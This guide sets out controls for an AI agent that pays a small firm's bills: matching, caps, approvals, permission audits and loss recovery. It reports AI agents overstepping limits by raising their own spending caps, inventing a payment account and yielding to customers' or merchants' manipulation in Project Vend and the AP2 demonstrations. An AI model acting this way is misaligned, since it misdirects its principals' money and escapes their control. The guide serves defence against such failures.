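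Three-way matching is good at catching an agent's errors. If the agent reads $1,150.00 as $115,000, the amount won't match the order. If it submits the same invoice twice, the second copy fails because the first already accounts for the full order. Matching doesn't catch false bank details, since the goods, quantities and prices can all be right while the money goes to a stranger's account. The account number needs a separate check against the firm's supplier list.

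Some bills, such as rent and electricity, have no order or delivery to match. The firm can compare those with a contract or with earlier bills. It will probably want to accept small differences on other invoices, such as $8 of extra shipping. It needs to limit the monthly total of these differences as well as the amount per invoice, because an extra $20 on each of the agent's 20 small invoices adds up to $400.

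### Stopping a payment or flagging it

The same rule can stop a payment in one system and only report it in another. If the card issuer enforces a $2,000 monthly limit, it declines a purchase that would exceed that amount. If the limit is only a budget in accounting software that imports card transactions overnight, the purchase goes through and someone sees a warning the next morning.

| Rule | Can it stop the payment? |
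|---|---|
| Budget | Yes, if the software checks it before the order or the issuer enforces it |
| Approval threshold | Yes, if the agent can't pay until a person approves |
| Three-way match | Usually for invoices; rarely for card purchases, which the firm often pays for before delivery |
| Receipt and stated purpose | No, but a missing receipt can lock the card for later purchases |
| Monthly review of the statement | No |

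In the worst-case sum, a rule that stops payments can set C, the limit per period. A rule that only flags them can't set C, but it can reduce k, the number of periods before someone steps in, if a person reads the flags. If a compromised card would otherwise go unnoticed for two months, a person who reads the flags every week and acts on them would reduce the possible loss from $6,000 to $4,000, not counting any over-captures.

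Expense software often calls both kinds of rule a "policy". The firm should ask the vendor whether each rule declines a payment, holds it or sends a notice, and then test the rule with a small purchase that breaks it.

### Splitting a purchase to stay under a limit

US government agencies give many employees purchase cards, with rules much like a company's, and publish audits of how well the rules work. One recurring problem is the split purchase, in which someone divides a purchase to keep each part below a limit.

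A cardholder at the Federal Aviation Administration arranged for a vendor to bill a $24,591 purchase over several months, which kept each charge below the cardholder's single-purchase limit. Bureaucracy Times' *DOT Has a $123 Million Purchase-Card Problem. DOT Disputes the Math* (2026) describes the audit that found this, which the Department of Transportation's inspector general published in September. NARA OIG's *Audit of NARA's Purchase Card Program* (2025) describes a purchase split within a minute at the National Archives. A cardholder with a $5,000 limit paid one merchant $3,209.77 and then $2,584.94 a minute later. Both charges were for one truck shipment and appeared on the same invoice.

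People also split purchases without meaning to cheat. VA OIG's *Alleged Split Purchases VA St Louis Health Care System* traces many improper purchases to the hospital system's accounting department, whose guidance contradicted the federal rules. An agent could make a similar mistake. If it is told to furnish a meeting room and never spend more than $200 at once, it may conclude that four $150 orders satisfy both instructions.

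A limit on each payment needs a second limit on the total, because an agent could otherwise pay a $3,000 bill in six parts of $500 and never exceed the firm's $500 limit. The software should add up everything the agent pays to one supplier over a rolling period, across all cards and accounts.

The period over which purchases are totaled affects which split purchases a check will catch. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) searched a year of its card data for days when one card's purchases exceeded the $10,000 limit. VA OIG's *Fiscal Year 2023 Risk Assessment of VA's Charge Card Program* (2024) reports 12,144 potential split purchases, worth over $188 million, or 3.43% of spending. The reviewers didn't examine them individually, and some were probably unrelated purchases on a busy day. A one-day total would miss a bill spread over several months, as in the aviation case. For a firm with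 30 supplier payments a month, a 30-day total for each supplier should catch most splits without many false alarms.

### When nobody enforces the paperwork

Expense rules can also fail in ways other than splitting. The Transportation auditors sampled 107 purchases from fiscal years 2023 and 2024 and found that 45 of them, worth $778,977, failed at least one required control. They projected from this sample that about $123 million of purchases, or 34% of the spending they examined, had a similar failure. The department argued for a figure of $280,775, the value of the ten sampled purchases that broke the rules on competition.

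The larger figure better reflects how often employees skip a control, but it doesn't measure theft or waste. In 21 of the sampled purchases, for example, the cardholder had no record that an official had confirmed the money was available. The rule required this confirmation, but the card worked without it.

GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, estimated that nearly 41% of purchases on government cards in the year to June 2006 failed basic tests of proper approval and of receipt by someone other than the cardholder. GAO's *Government Purchase Cards* reports that 22% of small purchases in 2014 lacked complete approval records, although the auditors found little evidence of potential fraud. Most missing records probably don't conceal a bad purchase, but without them a reviewer can't tell a good purchase from a bad one, so the firm should have software refuse incomplete requests.

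At the Transportation Department, employees with no authority to buy agreed to five services worth a total of $14,706, and cardholders were then asked to pay the invoices. An agent can do the same by accepting a contract or a free trial that later becomes a paid subscription. The firm may already owe the money when the invoice arrives, so a person needs to approve the agreement as well as the payment.

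At the National Archives, the auditors looked at 24 purchases from merchant types that cards normally block. For 19 of them, the agency hadn't obtained enough information to justify the exception, and each exception stayed open until someone removed it. An exception for the firm's agent should have an end date from the start.

### What fraud examiners found

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) has the largest collection of data on employees who cheat their employers. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases that its members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. The median loss was $104,000, and a typical fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it.

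| Type of fraud | Share of cases | Median loss | Median time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing, such as invoices from a shell company | 21% | $90,000 | 14 months |
| Expense reimbursements | 13% | $36,000 | 18 months |
| Check and payment tampering | 10% | $114,000 | 13 months |

Small companies have particular reason to worry about invoices. Billing fraud occurred in 28% of cases at organizations with fewer than 100 employees, compared with 18% at larger ones.

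ACFE also compared organizations with and without each of 18 controls. Where managers regularly reviewed transactions and accounts, the median loss was $84,000, compared with $186,000 where they didn't, and detection took 10 months instead of 18. Organizations that held surprise audits had losses half as large and detected fraud twice as fast. Some of this difference may arise because companies that hold surprise audits are probably careful in other ways. The study also excludes undiscovered frauds. Still, reviews and surprise audits are cheap for a firm with one agent, and among the small organizations in the study, only 41% had reviews and only 16% had surprise audits.

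### What carries over to an agent

Separating the requester from the approver and adding up payments to catch purchases split to stay under an approval limit both carry over well to AI agents, because neither control depends on why the spender went wrong.

An agent can lose a firm's money much faster than a dishonest employee. The frauds in ACFE's study cost a median of $9,400 for each month they lasted, partly because an employee who steals has to avoid attention. If the owner released the agent's ten large supplier payments without reading them, $35,500 could go to the wrong accounts in a day, which is nearly four months of losses at the median rate. A monthly review that suits a bookkeeper is too slow for an agent, so the firm should check the agent's payments at least weekly and rely mainly on rules that block improper payments.

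Supporting documents are also weaker evidence when an agent writes them. Employees who commit fraud often forge such documents. Fake physical documents appeared in 39% of ACFE's cases, and fake electronic ones in 28%. An agent can write a purchase order, a reason for the purchase and a summary in seconds, but these don't corroborate each other because they all come from the agent. It might also make up details without intending to deceive, such as a plausible delivery date when the real one is missing.

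The firm should therefore get each part of the match from a different source. A person approves the order before the agent places it, the office manager records the delivery, and the supplier sends the invoice to a mailbox where the agent can read messages but can't edit or delete them. The software should keep the original order with its date, so nobody can write an order afterwards to fit an invoice.

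People also notice things about a colleague that they won't notice about software. Tips uncovered 43% of the frauds in ACFE's study, and more than half of the tips came from employees. In 84% of cases, the fraudster had shown some behavioral warning sign, such as living beyond their means, which an agent can't do. About a third of the tips came from suppliers and customers, who can still report an odd order or a missing payment if the firm gives them a person's contact details.

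Some companies rotate jobs or require vacations, partly so that another employee does the absent person's work and sees the records. In ACFE's data, the median loss was $65,000 at companies that did this and $128,000 at those that didn't. The firm could do the same with its agent by pausing it for one payment day every few months and having the office manager prepare the payments from the original invoices. This would expose a supplier that only the agent had ever dealt with.

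### Bad judgment with nobody attacking

An agent can follow every rule and still run a business badly. In a 2025 experiment called Project Vend, Anthropic and the AI testing company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers.

When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost about $15 online, the model only said it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than they had cost and let customers talk it into discounts. For a time, it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. The value of the business fell from about $1,000 to less than $800.

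The model had permission to set prices and give discounts, so a spending cap would have limited these losses without preventing them. Current models are much more capable, and the shop did better in a second phase later that year, partly because the model had to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price, which is effectively an expense rule. The firm could apply a similar rule to its agent by requiring a second price quote for anything over $100 and having software reject a price far above the last one the firm paid.

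The made-up account number is the more serious error, because an agent that invents one by mistake can misdirect money as effectively as a scammer. The number should always come from the firm's records.

### Limiting the number of changes

Companies usually set expense rules in dollars, but limiting the number of exceptions sometimes protects more money. *ActWithin* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) works out when this happens for a batch of payments whose recipients may change at the last minute. Three of the paper's four authors work for FluxA, a payments company, so they have a commercial interest in the subject.

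In their example, an agent must make payouts of 12, 4, 4 and 4 units. Before leaving, the payer approves an original and an alternative recipient for each payout, and a rule that at most one recipient may change. The business then decides to change the recipient of the 12-unit payout. The payments fall due before the system that executes them can verify this decision, and a compromised agent holds valid permission for both versions of every payment.

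Suppose the payer enforces the rule by capping the total amount sent to alternative recipients. The cap has to be at least 12 to allow the one change the business wanted. But three payouts of 4 also add up to 12. The agent could send the 12-unit payout to the old recipient and all three smaller payouts to alternatives, so all 24 units would go to the wrong place.

A limit of one change blocks this. The agent can still send the 12 units to the old recipient and one payout of 4 to an alternative, but it can send the other two payouts only to their original recipients, which is correct.

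| Limit on alternative recipients | Wrong payments in the worst case | Amount at risk |
|---|---|---|
| At most 12 units in total | 12 to the old recipient; 4, 4 and 4 to alternatives | 24 |
| At most one change | 12 to the old recipient; 4 to one alternative | 16 |

No limit can reduce the 16 units at risk further without blocking a plan the payer approved. If the business had decided to change one of the 4-unit payouts instead, the same four payments would have been correct. The system can't distinguish the two cases without information about which decision the business made. If it can verify that decision before paying, the amount at risk falls to zero.

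The example is a best case, because the paper's formula shows that a limit on changes can cut the worst-case loss by at most one third when a quarter of the payments may change. In batches of 16 to 64 payments with a quarter of them changeable, the worst-case loss fell by 16.23% to 16.88% for simulated bank transfers and by 10.12% to 12.52% for amounts from a set of test scenarios. When only one payment in a batch of 64 could change, the reduction for the simulated transfers was 1.32%. The two limits perform equally well if all the payments are the same size or if at least half of them may change.

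These are worst-case calculations, so they don't measure how often a real agent would misdirect money. Zheng and colleagues also ran one batch of eight payments on a local copy of a crypto-wallet system. All 37 approved plans went through under both limits, and the limit on changes reduced the worst loss by 13.74%.

The commercial interest matters less because the paper discloses it, reports that the gains are small, and says that an ordinary count limit works just as well if someone sets it correctly. The count has to include changes the agent could make by any route, and renewing the agent's permission must not reset it.

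The firm avoids most of this problem because its agent can't edit the list of approved payees. But the same reasoning applies to other exceptions, such as price differences on invoices. If the firm lets the agent accept up to two differences a month, of at most $20 each, a compromised agent can't use the allowance on all 20 small invoices.

### Approvers with too much to read

Sending every exception to a person works only if that person has time to review each one. Someone who approves dozens of requests a day, nearly all of them fine, will tend to stop reading them, a problem called approval fatigue.

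Some approvers at the VA have an extreme workload. VA policy lets an official who approves prosthetics purchases oversee up to 40 card accounts, and 19 officials were over that limit in the year to March 2026. Together they were responsible for about 923,000 purchases worth $864 million. Bureaucracy Times' *Nineteen Officials Are Supposed to Watch $864 Million in Prosthetics Purchases* (2026) calculates that this is about 190 purchases per official per working day. An official who did nothing else in an eight-hour day would have two and a half minutes for each.

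The VA's inspector general didn't report that any of these purchases was improper, so the figures show how little time the officials had, not how many mistakes they missed. They also show a flaw in the rule, which limits accounts but not purchases, because an agent with a single account can produce hundreds of requests.

Overloaded approvers may also respond late. In two of the 49 purchases that auditors sampled at the National Archives, the approving official hadn't signed off on the monthly statement before the bank's system closed it automatically. The firm should set unanswered requests to expire without payment.

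The best protection against approval fatigue is to ask less often. If the owner had to approve all 30 supplier payments and, say, 50 small card purchases a month, only one request in eight would be for a large payment. With thresholds, the owner sees just the ten large payments and a few exceptions. Reviewing the large payments at five minutes each takes 50 minutes a month and covers 89% of supplier spending.

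Each approval request should show the payee, the amount, the account number from the firm's records and anything that has changed since the last payment. Ordinary software should fill in these details, and the agent's explanation can go below them. The firm should also cap the number of requests the agent can make in a day and treat a sudden rush as a reason to pause the agent.

### When the approver is another agent

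Project Vend's second phase is some evidence against relying on a second AI agent to approve requests, even though an agent doesn't tire as a human approver does. Anthropic added an AI manager to supervise the AI shopkeeper, and discounts fell by about 80%. But when the shopkeeper asked to be lenient with a customer over money, the manager agreed about eight times as often as it refused. The manager also tripled the number of refunds. Both agents ran on the same kind of model and seem to have shared its tendency to please people.

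The camera purchase in the AP2 demonstrations failed in a similar way, when a checking model accepted a merchant's excuse for a higher limit. The text that misled one model also reached the other.

A second agent is still useful if it can only refuse a payment or refer it to a person for review. Because it can't approve payments, it can't increase the worst-case loss, and its mistakes only cause delays. It should preferably run on a different model and read the original invoice instead of the first agent's summary.

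### An approval table for the firm

These rules use the limits already on the agent's card and bank accounts. They assume the owner and the office manager are both available, and that a payment waits if neither answers.

| Request | Before the agent can pay or agree | Check afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Card purchase up to $200 at a listed shop | No approval, within the $2,000 monthly limit | Office manager compares receipts with deliveries each week |
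| Card purchases at one shop totaling over $400 in seven days | Office manager approves, if the firm has a live check that can decline the purchase | Without a live check, software flags the total the same day |
| Purchase over $200, or from a new shop | Office manager approves the order and issues a single-use card capped near its price | Office manager records the delivery |
| Invoice up to $500 that matches its order and delivery | No further approval; agent pays from its $5,000 account, up to $1,000 a day | Owner reads the list of payments each week |
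| Invoices from one supplier totaling over $1,000 in 30 days | Owner approves any further payment | Owner looks for split orders |
| Invoice over $500, or one that fails the match | Agent prepares the payment; owner checks it against the firm's records and releases it | Office manager reviews a few at random each month |
| New supplier or new bank details | Owner confirms them by phone and enters them; the agent can't | Office manager checks the list of changes each month |
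| Contract, subscription or free trial | Owner approves before the agent accepts | Owner reviews subscriptions every three months |
| Higher limit, new exception or new approver | Owner makes the change and the office manager confirms it | The exception ends on a set date |

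## Checking the whole set-up for gaps

The firm's approval table relies on controls at several companies, and each control works only if someone has set it correctly and the agent can't alter it. The firm should audit the whole set-up before switching the agent on. The office manager is more likely than the owner to notice a mistake, because the owner chose most of the settings. The audit should take about an afternoon.

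### Who can change each limit

*I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) found in October that AI agents sometimes raised their own spending caps. The audit therefore starts with the power to change the limits. For each control, the auditor lists every person, access key and piece of software that holds the powers below, then removes the agent from every list.

| Power | Who should hold it | Where the agent might still have it |
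|---|---|---|
| Raise a limit or add an exception | Owner, with the office manager's confirmation | An access key or app login that can edit card settings |
| Receive passcodes and password resets | Owner | A shared mailbox, forwarded email, or text messages that also appear on a computer |
| Add a payee or change an account number | Owner | Accounting software that copies new suppliers to the bank |
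| Issue a card | Office manager | A tool that lets the agent create cards |
| Invite a user or edit an approval rule | Owner | An old administrator login that nobody closed |

A provider's approval features may not cover all of these powers. Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals* describes rules that hold an action until a second person approves it. A business can apply them to adding a bank account, inviting an administrator or changing an approval rule. Issuing a card and raising a card's limit aren't on Stripe's list of covered actions, so the firm has to control those through permissions.

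On Stripe, that means giving the agent a restricted key instead of the account's secret key, as Stripe's *Restricted API keys* recommends. A restricted key can be set to none, read or write for each kind of record. Every setting starts at none, unless the key was copied from another one, in which case it starts with that key's permissions. Stripe's *API permissions reference* lists the permission each request needs, so the auditor can look up the one for creating cards and confirm that the agent's key lacks it. A replaced key can keep working for up to seven days, so the auditor should also check that any old key has expired.

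Stripe also lets a business mark a key as belonging to an agent. By default, a person must then approve the agent's refunds, payouts and outgoing payments. Some of these approvals exist only for marked keys, so the business shouldn't give its agent an unmarked key. An administrator can edit or delete the default rules, which is another reason not to make the agent an administrator.

Monitoring software needs the same scrutiny. Stripe suggests having an agent scan transactions and freeze a card when something looks wrong. In its examples, freezing a card and changing its limit are both updates to the same card record, so a key that lets the agent freeze a card probably also lets it change the limit. The firm using the agent could let it only read transactions and raise an alarm, and have a small program without a language model freeze the card.

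An approval rule can also fail to cover adding a recipient. Stripe's *Treasury for agents*, a guide to connecting agents to a business's Stripe accounts, describes separate permissions for setting up a recipient and for sending money. By default, a person reviews any action that moves live money. Setting up a recipient doesn't move money, so the firm shouldn't assume that the review covers it. The simplest remedy is to withhold the agent's permission to set up recipients.

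### Passcodes and recovery messages

Circle, which issues the digital dollar USDC and offers cryptocurrency wallets for agents, warns customers never to give an AI agent unrestricted access to their email. Anyone who can read the inbox can use an emailed passcode to log in to the wallet and change its spending policies. Circle tells the owner to enter the code personally.

The same problem affects any bank, card issuer or accounting company that sends codes or password resets by email. The firm should give the agent a separate mailbox for invoices and register the firm's financial accounts to an address the agent can't read. The auditor can then request a code from each provider and look for it everywhere the agent has access. This may turn up a forwarding rule that the owner set before a vacation and forgot about.

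Some wallets are designed to keep these powers from the agent. According to Coinbase, an agent using its payment tools can't set spending limits, add funds or send money to arbitrary addresses. Only the owner can do these things, through the wallet's interface, so the agent must not be able to operate that interface.

### Costs that the card limit doesn't cover

A compromised agent can also cost the firm money without using its own card or bank login. The auditor can use this checklist to look for ways this could happen.

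| Route | Gap | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Cards stored with merchants | The shop may charge the owner's card | Open a separate shop account for the agent, with only its own card in it |
| Cloud services billed by use | The bill grows before any payment is due | Set a cap that stops the service, and keep the agent out of the billing settings |
| Purchases on invoice | The supplier ships first, so the firm may already owe the money | Ask suppliers to accept only orders with a number from the office manager, and to keep the firm's credit limit low |
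| Cryptocurrency wallets | Payments don't pass through the firm's bank or card issuer | Withhold a wallet unless a task needs one, and keep the balance small |
| Requests to staff | A colleague may buy the item with another card | Have staff confirm the agent's requests with the owner, in person or by phone |
| Requests to call centres | An operator may accept an order that the website would refuse | Keep security answers away from the agent, and ask the company to turn off phone orders |

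The auditor should look for stored cards in app stores, travel sites and the browser, as well as in the firm's usual shops, and check for store credit and pay-later loans.

Providers may also loosen a control later, such as the approval that Link requires for each purchase. Stripe's *Giving agents the ability to pay* mentioned plans to let people choose when an agent could act without further approval. Such a setting can be useful, but the firm should check it after each product update.

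### Services billed by use

If the firm pays for the agent's language model by usage, an agent that keeps retrying a failed task all weekend will increase the bill without buying anything.

A cloud "budget" may only send a warning, without capping spending. According to Firebase, Google's service for building apps, its budget alerts don't pause services. Warnings can also arrive late. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, updates its budget figures up to three times a day, typically 8 to 12 hours apart. An agent that uses $25 of computing an hour could spend $300 in a 12-hour gap between updates.

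Google Cloud has begun to offer monthly spending caps. IT Brief UK reports that once a service reaches its cap, Google Cloud automatically restricts further billable use without deleting any data. During the public preview, each cap covers one service in one project. An agent that can use three services therefore needs three caps, and the firm shouldn't let it create projects or turn on new services.

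The agent must also be unable to change the caps. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* lists `billing.budgets.configureSpendCap` as the permission to check for a whole billing account and `billing.resourcebudgets.configureSpendCap` as the one for a single project. The agent's role should have neither.

The firm caps spending on its language-model service at $150 a month, so a compromise that spans the end of a month could cost $300.

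### Limits on a cryptocurrency wallet

Some online services sell data or computing to agents for small payments in stablecoins, digital tokens meant to keep the value of a currency such as the dollar. The firm's agent doesn't need these services, but an owner whose agent does can put limits on the wallet. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) recommends placing hard limits, such as spending caps and lists of approved payees, as close to the wallet as possible. The limits can then hold even if the software directing the agent misbehaves.

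Circle lets an owner cap each transfer and the total per day, week and month. If the owner sets no transfer limit, Circle applies a default of 100 USDC a month.

The totals matter because a limit on single transfers can fail to stop a harmful series. If the only limit were $20 per transfer, an agent making one transfer a minute could send $1,200 in an hour. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK: Blockchain Agent-to-Agent Payments* that repetition, splitting or timing can make a sequence of valid payments exceed what the owner intended. Several agents can also do this together while each stays within its own limits. An owner with ten agents should therefore add up their caps or fund them from one small balance.

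Suppose an owner sets caps of $20 per transfer, $50 a day, $100 a week and $200 a month, and that each total resets on a fixed date. A two-day compromise could touch three days, two weeks and two months. The daily cap would allow $150 in that time, the weekly cap $200 and the monthly cap $400. A transfer has to satisfy every cap, so the agent could send at most $150. In general, where a route has several caps on its total:

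**most that can leave = min(M, k₁ × C₁, k₂ × C₂, …)**

The letters mean the same as in the worst-case sum, with a separate k for each cap. The $20 cap per transfer isn't in the formula, because it limits the total only if something also limits the number of transfers.

An owner could also look for a wallet with a lifetime spending limit. Cross River offers this kind of limit on cards, and a customer can combine it with a daily limit, such as $500 a day and $1,000 in total. The card stops working once it reaches the lifetime limit, however long a compromise lasts.

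Circle's caps also have some gaps involving contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain, and allowances, which let another party draw tokens from a wallet later, much like a pull payment.

| Gap in the caps | Remedy |
|---|---|
| They cover only USDC and its euro equivalent, EURC | Keep no other tokens in the wallet |
| They don't restrict which contracts the agent uses | List the permitted contracts on each blockchain |
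| They don't stop another party from using an allowance it already has | Cancel old allowances, and approve only the amount each payment needs |
| The owner can't try them out on a test network | Test them with a dollar or two of real money, sent to the owner's own address |

A confirmed transfer doesn't prove the seller delivered anything, as Zhang and colleagues also note, so the owner should match these payments with deliveries too.

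### What identity checks prevent

Gong observes that a software agent can't simply appear as a counterparty in traditional finance, because someone has to get through account opening, identity checks and money-laundering screening first. These checks make it harder for a compromised agent to open a second account without the owner knowing. They can also help investigators trace a scammer who received money at a bank.

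These checks establish who owns an account, but not who later gives the instructions. An agent with access to the firm's account uses an identity that the bank has already accepted. Zhang and colleagues similarly point out that a login confirms access without showing who is responsible for an action.

Identity checks at banks also don't cover every place money can go. Gong explains that software can already control an address on a public blockchain without opening an ordinary customer account. The owner's caps wouldn't apply to such an address, so the firm should make sure its lists of approved payees keep the agent from sending money there.

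The auditor should also look for copies of the owner's passport, tax number and other identity documents in folders the agent can read. Somebody could use them to apply for credit in the owner's name.

### Testing the controls safely

Many providers have a test mode that simulates payments without moving money. Stripe calls its version a sandbox. A person or a simple script should run the tests, using test credentials with the same permissions as the agent's. Asking the agent to attempt a forbidden purchase is a poor test because the model might decline to try, and the auditor would not learn whether the issuer's limit works.

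The first test should be a purchase that ought to succeed, to confirm that the account has funds. Stripe's *Testing Issuing* tells businesses to add test funds before simulating a purchase. If the auditor forgot to do this, a $201 purchase might fail for lack of money, and the cap would appear to work even if it didn't.

| Test | What the auditor does | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed purchase | Simulates a $150 purchase from a listed shop | Stripe approves it |
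| Purchase over the cap | Simulates a $201 purchase from the same shop | Stripe declines it without asking the firm's server |
| Late capture | Gets approval for $200, cancels the card, then captures $230 | The charge goes through, and the firm's software reports the extra $30 |
| Unlisted payee | Simulates a $150 purchase from a shop that isn't on the list | Stripe declines it |
| Revoked token | Reads a test record, revokes the token and tries again | The second request fails |

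The $201 purchase also tests for typing errors in the cap. Stripe's programming interface takes amounts in cents, so one extra zero would turn a $200 cap into a $2,000 one, and the $201 purchase would go through.

The late-capture test checks the firm's own alert, because the issuer isn't supposed to refuse the charge. Stripe lets a tester capture the same authorization more than once, so the auditor should also try a duplicate charge. A simulated forced capture, which is made without approval, should set off the alert too.

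After revoking the token, the auditor should note how long requests take to start failing and check that the agent's software can't renew its access. Revoking an agent's connection to Stripe removes access only for the account and environment shown on the screen. If the auditor revokes it in the sandbox, the live connection still works. If nobody revokes an OAuth connection, it can last up to 14 days after the owner approves it.

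Sandbox tests can't show how a real merchant or bank will behave, because card networks and payment providers don't process Stripe's sandbox payments. The live settings may also differ from the ones the auditor tested. The auditor should check the limit on the live card, since defaults vary even within one company. Stripe's *Treasury* page gives a US default of $30,000 per transaction and per day, compared with $500 a day for a new card created through Stripe Issuing.

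A few live tests can cost almost nothing. The owner can lower the card's purchase cap to $5, try to buy something for $6, and then restore the cap while the office manager watches. If the bank has no test mode, the auditor can use the agent's login to prepare a $1 payment to an unlisted account that the owner holds elsewhere. The bank should refuse the payment, but if it doesn't, the dollar goes to the owner's other account.

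The firm should repeat the tests every three months and whenever it changes the agent's model, connects a new account or hears that a provider has changed its product.

### The total before and after

Suppose the firm had carelessly given its agent the owner's banking password, a company credit card with a $25,000 limit, and a shop account that still has the owner's personal card on file, with a $15,000 limit. The table shows what a two-day compromise spanning the end of a month could cost before and after the firm adds its controls.

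| Route | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Operating account | $250,000 | $300, from two wrong electricity debits |
| Agent's card | $25,000 | $4,600 |
| Separate account for the agent | None | $5,000 |
| Owner's card stored at the shop | $15,000 | $0, once the firm removes it |
| Language model billed by use | No cap | $300 |
| Purchases on invoice | Whatever credit suppliers allow | $0, if suppliers insist on an order number |
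| **Total** | **At least $290,000** | **$10,200** |

The $250,000 counts only once because bank transfers, ACH pulls and the accounting software share the operating account. The $4,600 figure depends on the card's live check working.

The audit therefore shows that the total of $10,200 is above the firm's $10,000 loss limit. The earlier sums left out the language-model bill. The firm can correct this by keeping $4,500 in the agent's account instead of $5,000, which still covers its small invoices of $4,500 a month. The total then falls to $9,700, about 3% of the original figure.

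The bank's $1,000 daily limit on the agent's login could reduce the total further, to $8,200, but the firm should plan for $9,700 in case someone has set that limit wrong.

If the owner releases the ten large supplier payments without reading them, the total rises from $9,700 to $45,200. Noticing a compromise within two days matters less. Even if nobody notices for a week, the monthly caps and the account balance keep the total at $9,700, provided that the owner doesn't top up the account and the electricity company makes no further wrong debits.

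### Harms that a spending limit doesn't cover

The $9,700 includes only money. A compromised agent could email the firm's supplier list and account numbers to a stranger without making a payment, so no payment control would stop it. The firm should let the agent read only the records it needs for current payments, and have ordinary software hold any message that has an attachment and is going to a new address. Zhang and colleagues point out that public blockchain records also expose whom a wallet pays and when, so a firm that wants to keep its suppliers private shouldn't pay them through a public blockchain.

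An agent can also make promises that the firm has to honor. If it offers a customer 10% off orders worth $120,000 a year, the discount costs $12,000, which is more than the firm's whole loss limit. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the airline's website chatbot gave him wrong information about a refund. Whenever a message agrees to a price, a deadline or a contract term, the firm should have the agent save it as a draft for a person to send. The firm should also tell regular customers and suppliers who is authorized to make agreements on its behalf.

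Even a $20 payment can cause legal trouble if the recipient is under sanctions. Zhang and colleagues warn that agents tend to look for services that are reachable and compatible, without checking for sanctions or licences. A person should make those checks before adding anyone to the list of approved payees.

Finally, an agent can do damage by failing to pay. If it skips an insurance premium, or a cap blocks the payment, the firm could lose its cover. The firm should leave wages, taxes, rent and insurance to a person, with a reminder a few days before each payment is due.

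## Stopping payments and recovering losses

The firm's worst-case total excludes refunds, but the firm may recover some of the money. How much it recovers depends on how quickly someone acts and whether the law treats the payment as authorized by the firm.

Suppose the office manager finds a card charge and a bank transfer that nobody at the firm recognizes. The transfer is usually harder to recover. If two people are available, one should phone the bank at once while the other shuts off the agent's card and tokens. Nobody should ask the agent to undo the payments, because if someone is manipulating it, it might move more money or alter the records.

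| Step | How soon it works | What can still go through |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Freeze the card | Within seconds, for new authorizations | Captures of purchases already approved, and forced captures |
| 2. Revoke the agent's tokens and keys | At once if the service checks each token with the server that issued it; otherwise when the token expires | Payments the service has already sent or scheduled |
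| 3. Suspend the agent's bank login | When the bank or the firm's administrator disables it | Scheduled transfers, released batches, and ACH pulls by companies that have the account number |
| 4. Recall or dispute the payments | The same day if the bank hasn't sent them; otherwise days or weeks | Money the recipient has already withdrawn |
| 5. Copy the records | The same day | Not applicable |

Only the merchant can cancel a purchase the issuer has already approved, so the firm should phone the merchant before the order ships. Freezing the card makes the issuer decline new purchases charged to it under a signed mandate, even if the mandate does not expire for weeks.

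When replacing a key, the firm should make the old one expire immediately. It should ask the bank to end open sessions for the bank login and cancel scheduled payments. The firm should then remove any unfamiliar company from the debit filter. A consumer can stop a recurring debit by telling the bank at least three business days before it is due.

Whoever phones the bank should write down the time and the name of the person who answered, because liability can depend on when the bank was told. Under the May version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026), a delegate's transactions count as authorized until the customer has told the bank otherwise and the bank has had a reasonable opportunity to act. The customer may therefore still bear the loss from a transfer that leaves ten minutes after the call.

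The records should include the owner's original instructions, the agent's logs, any mandates, the order confirmations, and the approved and captured amounts. The firm should copy them to a place the agent can't write to before closing its account with the agent's provider, since closing the account may delete the logs. Stripe says that linking a refund to its original purchase is "an inexact science" and that it may link a refund to an unrelated purchase or to none, so someone should match refunds by merchant and amount.

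### When a consumer lends out a card

In US consumer law, a payment is "unauthorized" if whoever made it lacked the customer's permission, even if the issuer approved it.

Regulation Z, the federal rule on consumer credit, limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorized use of a credit card to $50. The limit doesn't apply if the user had actual, implied or apparent authority. Apparent authority means the cardholder's own conduct made the user look entitled to pay.

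An Alabama appeals court applied this test in 1978 in Martin v. American Express. Martin had lent his card to a business associate and told him to charge no more than $500. The associate charged about $5,300, and the court held Martin responsible because he had voluntarily let the associate use the card. An owner who gives an agent a card number and types "spend no more than $200" is in much the same position.

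Regulation Z also lets a consumer dispute billing errors, such as a wrong amount or goods that never arrived. The consumer must write to the issuer within 60 days of the first statement showing the charge, and can withhold the disputed amount while the issuer investigates. The issuer must resolve the dispute within two billing cycles, and within 90 days at most.

The firm gets less help than a consumer. The $50 limit also covers business credit cards, but an issuer that provides ten or more cards for a company's employees can agree on different terms with the company. The billing-error rules cover only consumer credit. A prepaid business card has neither protection, so the firm depends on its contract and the card network's rules. For a card used by an agent, though, the hard limit on the balance probably matters more than these missing protections.

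### When a consumer shares a login

Regulation E covers electronic payments from consumers' accounts, including debit cards, ACH and instant transfers, but generally not wires. When a thief uses a stolen card or password, the consumer loses at most $50 if they report the theft within two business days of learning about it, and at most $500 if they report it later. But a consumer who doesn't report an unauthorized transfer within 60 days after the bank sends the statement showing it can lose everything the thief takes after those 60 days.

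The bank has to prove that a disputed transfer was authorized. It normally has ten business days to investigate, or 45 days if it provisionally credits the money. It can't increase the customer's share of the loss by arguing that the customer was careless.

These protections mostly don't apply when the customer gave the other party access. Under the regulation's official commentary, a consumer who gives someone a card or password is fully liable for what that person does with it, even beyond the permission given, until the consumer tells the bank that the permission has ended. If an owner tells the bank at noon that an agent's permission has ended, the owner has a good claim to a refund of $3,000 the agent sends at three o'clock, but probably no claim if the agent sent the money at eleven that morning.

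The commentary was written with people such as relatives and co-workers in mind. It is unsettled whether software counts as a "person" to whom a consumer can give access or is only a tool the consumer uses. Under either reading, the owner would likely bear the loss from an agent's own mistake. The answer matters more when an attacker steers the agent, because the owner could then argue that the attacker started the transfer and that the owner never gave the attacker access.

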